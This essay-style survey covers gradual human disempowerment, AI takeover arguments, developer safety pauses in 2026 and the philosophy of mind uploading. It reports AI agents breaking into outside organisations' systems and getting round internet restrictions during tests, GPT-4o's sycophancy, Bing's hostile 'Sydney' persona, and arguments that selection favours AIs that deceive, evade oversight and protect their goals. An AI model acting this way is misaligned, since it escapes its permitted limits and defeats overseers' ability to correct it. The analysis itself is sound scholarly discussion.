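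In the optimistic case, people own the machines and live on the income from them. Moravec described this as "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Governments would tax robot industries, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the pension age towards birth. He modelled this on the Gulf monarchies of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil and foreign workers had given citizens free health care, education and undemanding jobs within one generation.

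Existing private wealth would not be enough to support everyone. Households worldwide own roughly $450 trillion, or about $56,000 per person, and an equal share would earn $2,800 a year at a 5 per cent return. The World Inequality Report of 2022 estimated that the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of this wealth, which is about $2,250 each and would earn around $110 a year. Even if their assets became ten times as valuable, each person would receive only about $1,100 a year. Owners of large portfolios could retire comfortably, but billions of others would depend on a government's willingness to tax those owners.

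Many of those billions live in countries with no large AI companies to tax. Moravec thought such countries could attract robot factories by charging lower taxes, since the factories would no longer need trained workers. He also recognised that a community that taxed too heavily would drive companies away. If every country undercuts its neighbours' taxes to avoid this, pensions could be small even though the factories are very productive.

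In Moravec's account, voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. Robots would have no vote, and their makers would build corporate law into their software so that companies would not be inclined to cheat. Law-abiding companies would have to withhold services from outlaws or suppress them by force, and any company that grew too large would have to split up. But Moravec expected companies competing for customers to develop detailed models of human psychology and to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". The same companies could steer how people vote, which weakens the safeguard the rest of his plan depends on.

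Moravec's explicit warning was about space. He expected companies to move dangerous research off the Earth, and some people to give up their legal rights, including the right to live on Earth, and their pensions for the freedom to turn themselves into machines. He used the name "Exes" for both these emigrants and the company divisions left in space when their parent firms failed. Nobody would supervise the Exes, and the former companies would be less bound by their built-in laws as they redesigned themselves. He suggested that Earth's companies might have to organise a planetary defence.

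Faster growth among the Exes would make this worse. If they began with a thousandth of Earth's resources and their economy grew by 10 per cent a year, against 2 per cent on Earth, it would be a thousand times larger than Earth's after about 183 years. People on Earth couldn't then defend themselves against a determined attack, so their safety would depend on how the Exes chose to behave.

### Whether law would restrain much stronger machines

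Robin Hanson thinks people could be safe among stronger beings without controlling them. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire to. They would look for low prices and protection from theft and violence, and would care much less about how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. He argued that people should judge future robots the same way. If the law that keeps peace among the robots also protects human property, people could live well on their savings in a world they barely understand.

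Chalmers replied in a footnote that machines much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that the machines' own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), Hanson had already answered a similar worry from readers of his blog. He argued that the rest of society doesn't kill retired people and take their savings because such a crime is hard to organise, the potential victims would hear of it early and fight back, and everyone else would wonder who was next. He quoted his 1994 example, in which short people could murder all the tall people tonight, but have tall friends and fear that blond people might be next. He concluded that machines should live and trade among people under shared institutions, because violence is more common between groups that live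 apart.

Replying to Chalmers in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) argued that conflicts between more and less capable beings are similar in kind to common conflicts between generations. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, summarised the proposed remedy as older generations using legal contracts to pay younger ones for certain kinds of loyalty. He doubted that people could offer machines more than the machines could gain by ignoring the contract, and he still saw no reason for machines to respect the human legal system. He added that both points depend heavily on what the machines want.

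The comparison with retired people is weaker than it looks. Workers gain from a rule that protects the old because they have parents and expect to be old themselves. Machines would not gain in the same way from a rule that protects biological humans, because they will never become biological humans.

However, the argument about who might be next doesn't depend on affection or old age. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay on LessWrong, treats law as a promise by a large majority to side with anyone who is attacked. Anyone who tries to organise others to break it risks punishment before enough of them have joined. This can protect powerless people even among machines with no compassion, as long as many machines of similar strength uphold the law. It fails if one machine, or a small group acting together, is stronger than everyone else combined.

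A rough calculation shows when machines would gain from robbing people. Suppose people own 1 per cent of everything and a great many machines own the rest. If the machines seized the human share and divided it, each would become about 1 per cent richer. But they would also show that a majority can get away with robbing a minority. If that raised a machine's chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point, the machine would be better off leaving people alone. People could therefore become safer as their share of resources fell, because machines would have less to gain from robbing them.

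But the added risk could be close to zero if the machines saw people as a special case. The LessWrong essay warns against an obvious dividing line, because everyone can then guess where the others will stop obeying the law, without the risk of discussing it first. It recommends a wide mixture of people, machines and combinations of the two, all under the same law. Moravec's plan would create such a dividing line, since it makes robots a separate class that pays the taxes and cannot vote.

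Historically, weaker groups have sometimes been displaced and sometimes protected. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that recognised the Black Hills as Sioux land. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills three years later. White settlers had little reason to fear that their own land would be taken next. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. By contrast, when Iraq invaded its much weaker neighbour Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove the invaders out within seven months. Its members cared about both the precedent the invasion would set and the oil.

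Hanson is right that weak property owners can survive among the strong, but only if some of the strong have their own reasons to enforce property rules. Whether future machines would have such reasons depends on how many of them there are, how evenly they share power, and whether they see people as a separate group.

### When states and firms no longer need people

People could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

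Suppose a government cares only about money, raises $70 of every $100 in revenue from workers, and could cut $10 from schools. If worse schooling eventually reduces what workers pay by a fifth, the government would lose $14 to save $10, so it keeps the funding. Once AI companies provide $95 of every $100, workers provide only $5. Losing a fifth of that costs the government $1, so the cut leaves it $9 better off.

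States also depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated police and armies would remove this chance to refuse, and that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Law could also become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand it, even if people still formally passed every statute.

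They make the same argument about culture. A belief that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If machines can keep ideas in circulation, even an ideology hostile to people could spread without human followers. AI systems can also supply patience, affection and entertainment more cheaply than people can, so individuals may come to prefer them and give up human company.

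Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people cross the resource threshold and lose influence over governments, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because suppliers stop making what people need.

According to the paper, even a healthy government that corrects a harmful economy moves the burden from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for their living, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. If those payments stopped, people might have nothing, whereas a worker who loses their savings can start again. Companies can also spend their growing profits on influencing the politicians who are supposed to regulate them.

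Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a closely related idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse" that economists have studied in oil states. A government funded by oil has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies everywhere a similar source of income. They want people to have AI tools that make them more productive, and they want ownership of AI to be spread widely, so that the powerful continue to need everyone else.

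Moravec admired the Gulf monarchies for looking after their citizens, and they do, though their rulers share little power. In his comparison, the foreign workers correspond to robots. These workers are the majority of residents in Kuwait and the Emirates, and they do not receive most of the benefits that citizens get. The monarchies are therefore good evidence that a state may support its citizens generously even if it doesn't need their taxes, but little evidence of how it would treat people it had never regarded as its own.

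Researchers disagree about whether oil itself makes governments less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a well-established democracy when it discovered large oilfields in 1969, and it has remained one. So a change in a government's source of revenue may matter less where institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and neither study covers a state that could do without its people entirely.

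### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but hardly any that makes things better, and show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers may empty a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Fear of AI could therefore lead to mass movements, bans or political conflict long before machines could do every job. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

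This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but opposition might not succeed. Workers have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them, so how early they act probably matters a great deal. A failed revolt could also lead the authorities to use more surveillance and fewer human soldiers. Jedlička expects events to branch or reverse and does not predict a good outcome.

Another objection is that people will own the machines. A minister who saw power slipping away to AI advisers could change the advisers' instructions. On this view, people as a group lose control only if the machines disobey or a few people take power from everyone else. The sceptical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the outcomes Kulveit and colleagues describe are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by machines with the wrong goals.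 It also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear, and that refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy AI might be a serious mistake.

Owning something does not always mean controlling it, however. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Yet English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688. The owners of powerful AI might notice an attempt to displace them and resist just as hard.

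They might still give up control willingly in return for something they would get sooner. A company's directors could accept a century of enormous profits knowing that nobody would be able to direct its machines afterwards. If their rivals did the same, directors who refused might lose the company before then. This supports the account of Kulveit and colleagues only if keeping people in charge puts a company at a large disadvantage. Where the disadvantage is small, as it often is when people choose the goals, an owner could keep control and remain competitive.

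Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. People and AI systems can sometimes gain power together. Someone with a competent AI lawyer, for example, may have more influence over a landlord than before. But when one party gains a larger share of votes, territory or command of an army, less is left for the others.

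### Whether selection favours machines that ignore people

According to the selection argument, if some people or machines sacrifice everything else to growth, they will eventually outnumber those who don't, whatever most of them would have preferred. This would happen even without bad decisions by those in charge. Bostrom made this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he questioned the assumption that evolution tends towards things people value.

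He described two bleak possibilities. In one, uploads buy specialised programs to do arithmetic, choose words and make decisions, until so little of the original mind remains that nobody is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but evolution favours those that work without stopping. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes his description of their life as "non-stop high-intensity drudgery". People may have evolved humour and music partly to show off their abilities to mates and allies. Programs could show theirs by letting others test copies of them, and so have less use for humour and music.

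Sotala compares this with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. Strands that copied themselves faster took over. After 74 rounds, the strands had shrunk from about 4,500 chemical units to 220, because they no longer needed the genes for infecting a cell. Sotala argues that human nature also depends on constraints, such as having separate minds and being unable to rewrite our own desires. If technology removes these constraints, minds that drop love or play may spread faster than minds that keep them.

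The experiment illustrates how selection discards what is no longer useful, but Spiegelman set the conditions. He supplied the copying enzyme and allowed little time between transfers, so only copying speed mattered. Selecting for something else would have produced a different result.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace people, deceive them and gain power. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for evolution by selection: members of a population vary, they pass on their differences, and some differences help them to spread.

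Small advantages add up if selection has enough time. Suppose 1 per cent of AI agents ignore human oversight, and this lets them multiply 2 per cent more than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of unsupervised to supervised agents then grows by 2 per cent each round, so the unsupervised ones become half the population after about 232 rounds. With an advantage of 20 per cent, this takes about 25 rounds. If oversight makes customers trust an agent more, the unsupervised agents are at a disadvantage and die out.

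AI systems meet all three conditions to some extent:

- **Variation.** Companies release different models, and customers give them different instructions and tools. But millions of copies of one model are identical, so there are far fewer distinct designs than there are running programs.
- **Inheritance.** A copy inherits everything, and a new model often inherits code, training methods and text from older ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations with it spread online and entered the training data of later models, and users could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies with a few lines of text. Developers can also remove a trait in a single step, which no animal breeder can do.
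- **Differential success.** Developers keep models that customers like and withdraw others. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' approval, and it withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI replaced the model that August, so many users complained that the company restored it for subscribers. It finally removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

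These examples look more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Buyers and developers decide which systems continue, so selection mostly favours what people want, including obedience. That can still cause harm, as the flattery did, because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. But for now, deliberate design changes AI much faster than blind selection does.

That would change if AI systems could earn money, pay for their own computers and copy themselves without anyone's permission. Selection would then favour whatever helped them spread, whether or not it helped people. Selection can also act on firms before then. A company that removes human checks may grow faster than its rivals even if every machine it owns follows its instructions. Hendrycks's argument is therefore more convincing about competing institutions today than about AI models escaping human choice.

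### How people might keep selection in check

Bostrom's solution was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a world government or a machine, and it would tax or forbid ways of growing that destroyed what people value. It could do this without being outcompeted because it would have no rivals. Sotala doubted that anyone would manage to build one. A single power with bad goals would also be very hard to remove, so a singleton could make permanent the kind of oppression it is meant to prevent.

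The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary version, an "AI Nanny" that would stop others from building more advanced AI until people understood the risks. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers noted that an AI Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would probably have built a more capable system that it couldn't control. Only an enormous international project might avoid this problem.

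Machines that protect their own goals could also resist selection without a world government. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal, because a future version with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. Moravec imagined that Exes would constantly redesign themselves but rarely change a core "constitution", and that a reputation for decency would help them find partners. But he also expected constitutions to evolve slowly, as some Exes did better than others. Chalmers pointed out that in a crisis a system might have to build a successor too quickly to get the successor's values right.

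The less such goals cost, the more slowly selection would wear them down. Suppose two equally rich agents earn 5 per cent a year, and one spends 1 per cent of its returns on things it values while the other reinvests everything. After a thousand years, the second is only about 1.6 times as rich as the first. Carl Shulman, in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), argued that patient agents could also expand first and spend their wealth later, and so hardly fall behind. By the same reasoning, a rich machine civilisation could keep eight billion people for a tiny fraction of its income. Even slight goodwill would be enough for it to do so, if the goodwill lasted, but without any goodwill, the low cost alone would not give it a reason to keep them.

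Rivals can also agree not to compete in certain ways. An agreement holds if cheats expect to lose more than they gain. If a secret project would earn a company $10 billion and the fine is $20 billion, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries stopped producing chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In 2018 scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities acted. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, but inspectors would find it harder to tell what the computers inside were doing. The ozone agreement also became easier once manufacturers had good substitutes, and it didn't require countries to give up a military advantage.

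### Evidence from 2026 on whether developers can hold back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is an example of premise 4, because whether the company would pause now depended on its rivals' progress.

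Companies nevertheless paused training several times that year. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks.

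*We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators without waiting for others to act, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Ten days after the piece appeared, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The release was consistent with Amodei's position, because he wanted companies to slow down together, but it also shows that a call for coordination changes little until others agree.

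OpenAI went further later that month, after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the company had paused other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they use tools. It also shelved a model planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). These decisions show that a leading company can give up a release for safety reasons even while competing with rivals. They did not stop those rivals, and Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.

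The US government could have made restraint binding on every American company, but President Donald Trump refused. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (CBS News, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The new channel with China is for discussing AI incidents, and it could help build the trust a binding agreement would need.

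The events of 2026 are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but only weak evidence that restraint can last. The reported pauses were mostly short, each company chose its own terms, and none had to accept falling behind a rival for years. The companies were also responding to break-ins and failed safety tests, which happen on a particular day and embarrass a particular firm. If people lost work or influence gradually, no company would have a similar reason to stop.

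## Whether a person or a conscious mind can outlast the biological brain

People who expected to lose to machines could try to become machines by uploading their minds. That would save them only if a person can survive the loss of the biological brain. Suppose a thousand accountants upload in a process that destroys their brains, and their clients notice no difference when the uploads take over the work. The accountants have changed bodies and lost little if uploading preserves people, but if it doesn't, they have died and left copies behind.

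An accountant would survive as an upload only if the upload were conscious and the same person as the accountant. A thousand uploads could all be conscious and still be new people who have the accountant's memories.

### Ways of uploading

Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin layers and record the neurons and connections in each, then load the results into a program that simulates the neurons. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, until no original neurons are left. Nondestructive uploading would need a scanner that could record a living brain in the same detail without harming it. Machines might also reconstruct people long after death from brain scans, videos and writings. Chalmers says he writes about the subject partly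 in the hope that someone will reconstruct him, if only to prove him wrong.

Nobody can do any of this with a human brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume, and a simulation would also need to capture how the cells behave and change.

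### The gradual-replacement argument

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. Chalmers is closer to the functionalists. He points out that nobody knows how silicon could produce experience, but nobody knows how neurons do it either.

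His main argument imagines replacing a brain bit by bit. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the fullest version, which has five premises:

1. A chip could do a neuron's job exactly, sending the signals the neuron would have sent in every situation.
2. If surgeons replaced all of a person's neurons in this way, one at a time, the person would behave normally throughout and describe their experiences just as before.
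3. If the finished silicon brain had no experiences, they must have either vanished suddenly at one replacement or faded over many.
4. They would not vanish suddenly.
5. They would not fade without the person noticing.

It follows that the silicon brain is conscious.

If a person's experience vanished suddenly as chips replaced neurons, surgeons could turn it on and off by switching between one neuron and its chip. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like this. The surgeons could also replace the neuron in smaller pieces, until replacing a few molecules determined whether the person had any experience.

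Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, whose brain is half silicon, at a basketball game. Joe praises the players' bright red and yellow shirts but sees only a dull pink and brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a mild twinge. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell every shade apart.

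This argument leaves open whether silicon might produce different experiences, such as blue where a neuron produces red. Chalmers therefore imagines a backup chip for part of a person's brain, and a switch that changes which of them is in use. If the chip and the neurons produced different colours, an apple would look red, then blue, then red again as someone flipped the switch. The person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. People do miss large changes in what they see, but usually because they are attending to something else.

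### Objections from Searle and Seth

The philosopher John Searle rejected the premise about fading. He imagined a patient going blind as the chips go in, who wants to cry out but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Such a patient would understand their experience correctly but be unable to report it. Chalmers replies that the patient's remaining neurons work exactly as they did before, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the new horror. His reply seems right unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

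Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allowed that someone might build a conscious, thinking machine from silicon chips. He denied that running a program would be enough, because a program manipulates symbols without attaching any meaning to them.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, rejects the premise that a chip could do a neuron's job. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he gives the example of neurons that apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. He argues that a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), also by Seth, adds an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by drifting through cell membranes, so chips would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places.

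The waste example is weaker than it looks, because a chip might calculate when a living cell would have fired without producing any waste itself. The nitric oxide example is harder to answer, because the chips would sit among living neurons that release and respond to the gas. The argument depends on these half-replaced brains, because experience would have to fade in them.

Chalmers thinks technical obstacles don't matter, because the argument is about what would happen if the replacement were exact. Seth answers that imagining something the laws of nature probably rule out tells us little about the actual world. Chalmers concedes that if silicon can't do a neuron's job, his conclusion doesn't apply to silicon brains. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the conclusion is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can support consciousness.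 So the argument supports consciousness in uploads that closely copy the brain's workings, but gives no support for it in chatbots or heavily simplified uploads.

Mogensen also suggests how experience could end without vanishing suddenly or fading. Consciousness may have vague boundaries, as baldness does, and the brain activity behind an experience may work only as a whole. Replacing neurons could then make it unclear whether the person was having the experience at all, without making the experience dimmer. He calls his reliance on the second assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

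### Whether consciousness needs life

Seth's positive case starts from the theory that people perceive the brain's best guesses about the world, which it keeps correcting against the senses. The brain also makes guesses about the body's state, such as its heart rate and oxygen level, to regulate the body and keep it alive. He thinks moods and emotions are how this regulation feels, which is why they are mostly good or bad. Even single cells must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive. A computer doesn't have to do any of this to keep running a program.

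He adds that a simulated brain might experience nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Chalmers agrees about storms but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. They disagree about whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing, and neither example settles that question.

Even sympathetic readers have doubts about Seth's explanation. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks the theory of prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might also occur in nonliving things. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who think that life is a kind of computation. If they are right, showing that consciousness needs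 life would not rule out a conscious computer.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a different problem for biological theorists. If they say that computers will never be able to do something a conscious animal does, they have to name the ability and show that computers can't have it. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel doubts that they can do this even for a frog. If they say instead that a computer could do everything the frog does and still feel nothing, then consciousness would make no difference to anything we normally associate with having a mind. He also thinks that intelligent aliens have probably evolved with very different chemistry, and that it would be odd if only creatures built like us were conscious.

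Seth admits that he has no decisive argument and that his view is in the minority. His examples give good reason to doubt that anyone could replace a neuron perfectly, but they give much weaker support to the claim that only living things are conscious.

### What research on AI systems can show

Current research on AI cannot settle the dispute. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed checking AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that shares information across the whole system. Researchers can establish whether a system has these features, but the method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and biological theorists reject it. The theories are also unsettled. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported that it had tested two leading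 theories on 256 people, and the results contradicted important predictions of both.

Asking chatbots whether they feel anything doesn't help much either, because they are trained on text in which people describe their feelings. In a 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the internal pattern for a concept in language models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The best model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that some of its reports depend on what is happening inside it and don't just repeat human phrases, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

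Uploads would raise the same problem, but their testimony would be more persuasive. If Chalmers's first two premises are true, someone with a silicon brain would insist that nothing had changed, whether or not they were conscious. The blogger Stephen Downes reports that Schwitzgebel calls this the "audience problem", because anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious has no reason to believe the testimony. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced anyway once their friends and relatives have had partial replacements and seem normal.

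Competition would not correct a mistaken belief that uploads are conscious. An upload that felt nothing would do the same work as one that had feelings, so employers and customers would have no reason to prefer the conscious one. Everyone could upload because earlier uploads said they were conscious, which they would say whether or not it was true.

### Whether the upload would be the same person

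Even if uploads are conscious, that isn't enough to show that the original person survives. Chalmers gives the example of an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If Chalmers were killed, he would still be dead, and his twin's survival would be only some consolation.

Three kinds of theory describe what a person needs to survive. Psychological theories require memories and character to continue in the right way. Biological theories require the brain or the living body to continue. Closest-continuer theories identify the person with whichever later being is most closely related to them.

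| Theory | Destructive uploading | Nondestructive uploading | Gradual uploading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Survives as the upload | Both the original and the upload have a claim | Survives as the upload |
| Biological | Dies | Survives as the original | Dies, though it is hard to say when |
| Closest continuer | Survives as the upload | Survives as the original | Survives as the upload |

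Nondestructive uploading, which leaves the original brain intact, is a problem for the psychological view. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood, but they can't both be Dave, because they would then be the same person, yet they can be in different places at the same time. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and marriage. If DigiDave is only a copy when the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original would make DigiDave Dave.

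The closest-continuer view avoids this, but it implies that whether Dave survives as the upload depends on an event in another room that makes no difference to the upload. The upload is Dave if the equipment that should destroy his brain works, and somebody else if it jams.

Gradual uploading is the hardest case for the biological view. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, or about 330 neurons every second. Dave is surely still Dave after one month, and no later month seems more likely to kill him than the first. A biological theorist can answer that he dies by degrees, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald. But the body also replaces much of the brain's matter over the years, and nobody thinks that kills people, so the theorist needs to explain why living replacements preserve Dave and silicon ones do not.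 Someone who accepts Seth's view of consciousness has an answer, so the questions of survival and consciousness are connected here.

Chalmers argues that if gradual uploading works over 100 months, it is hard to see why it shouldn't work over an hour or a second, so instant destructive uploading might work too. A sceptic can reply that the half-replaced stages matter because they carry the person from one system to the other, just as a ship can remain the same ship while carpenters replace its planks, but a replica built next to it is a different ship. Chalmers is fairly confident about gradual uploading but says he would hesitate before destructive uploading.

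Other philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 38 per cent thought people would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31 per cent thought it would kill them. In a 2020 survey question about uploading itself, 54 per cent thought the person would die and 27 per cent thought they would survive.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about psychological continuity, not about whether a later person is the same person as them. In his example, surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with the old memories and character. Both are psychologically continuous with the original person, but they can't both be that person, since they are two people. Yet the operation hardly seems as bad as dying, because either half alone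 would have been enough for survival, and the success of the second transplant shouldn't turn survival into death.

On this view, uploading is about as good as ordinary survival if the upload's memories and character come from the person, whether or not we call the upload the same person. Parfit applied this even to a case in which a machine on Earth scans a man and creates a replica on Mars, but damages the man's heart, so he will die within days. Parfit thought this man's prospects were nearly as good as ordinary survival. Many people would find that impossible to believe if they were the one left on Earth. His argument shows that identity matters less than it seems when no original remains after the copying, but it does not remove the fear of being the original.

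### Whether uploading would be a sensible risk

Someone unsure about all these theories might still have to decide whether to upload. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014) collects essays on both sides, including two that doubt uploading would be wise.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar treats uploading as a bet. If Searle is right, a destructive upload kills the person and gains them nothing. If he is wrong, the person still gains less than it seems, because a society able to upload people would probably also have medicine that keeps bodies healthy for a very long time. Suppose uploading would give someone 1,000 more good years if it works, and medicine would give them 200. Uploading then offers more expected years only if its chance of preserving the person is above 20 per cent. For someone with a year to live, that chance need only exceed one in a thousand, so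 Agar's argument is much stronger for healthy people than for dying ones.

Competition could change this calculation without making uploading any safer. If people who stayed biological lost their incomes and could expect to live only ten more years, the break-even chance of surviving the upload would fall to 1 per cent. People who put their chance at 5 per cent might then reasonably upload, even though they thought it would probably kill them. If uploading doesn't preserve people, everyone who chose it would die, so the risk would not average out across the population.

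Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argue that the upload would probably not be the same person. Ordinary things last by following a continuous path through space and time. In destructive uploading, the person would have to jump from a skull to a computer in the form of data. Technicians could also load the same data into ten computers, and the person can't have jumped to all ten. A follower of Parfit can accept this and deny that being the same person matters. The objection is weaker against gradual uploading, where a working brain occupies the same place throughout.

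### What competition would do to an upload

An upload that preserved someone perfectly would still have to pay for its hardware. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes low-wage competition among uploads, which he calls ems. He assumes that programmers could make small adjustments to ems but would understand the brain too poorly to redesign it. Ems therefore remain recognisably human, and competition mainly affects which people are copied. He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred very productive people. Someone who uploaded might therefore survive unaltered but be unable to find work.

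Some ways of making a person more productive would leave their character intact, such as speeding up an emulation of their brain (an "em"). Hanson expects typical ems to run about a thousand times as fast as humans, so an em would experience a year in less than nine hours. It would keep its memories and tastes, but waiting one minute for a biological friend to reply would feel like almost 17 hours.

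Hanson also expects ems to make short-lived copies, called "spurs", that do a few hours' work and then end. He compares ending a spur to forgetting an afternoon. That fits Parfit's view, since another copy with nearly all the same memories carries on. However, if each spur is a separate person, the em economy would routinely end people's lives.

Editing is a greater threat to the person. Once programmers understand uploads well enough, an employer might pay more for one that never gets bored or misses its children. Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete redesign if it happens gradually, with enough psychological continuity at each stage. But suppose each upgrade preserves 99 per cent of someone's memories and character. After 100 upgrades, about 37 per cent of the original is left, and after 500, less than 1 per cent. By Chalmers's standard the person may have survived every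 step, but little of what Parfit thought mattered would be left. People also change a great deal between seven and seventy, but no employer chooses each change to get more work out of them.

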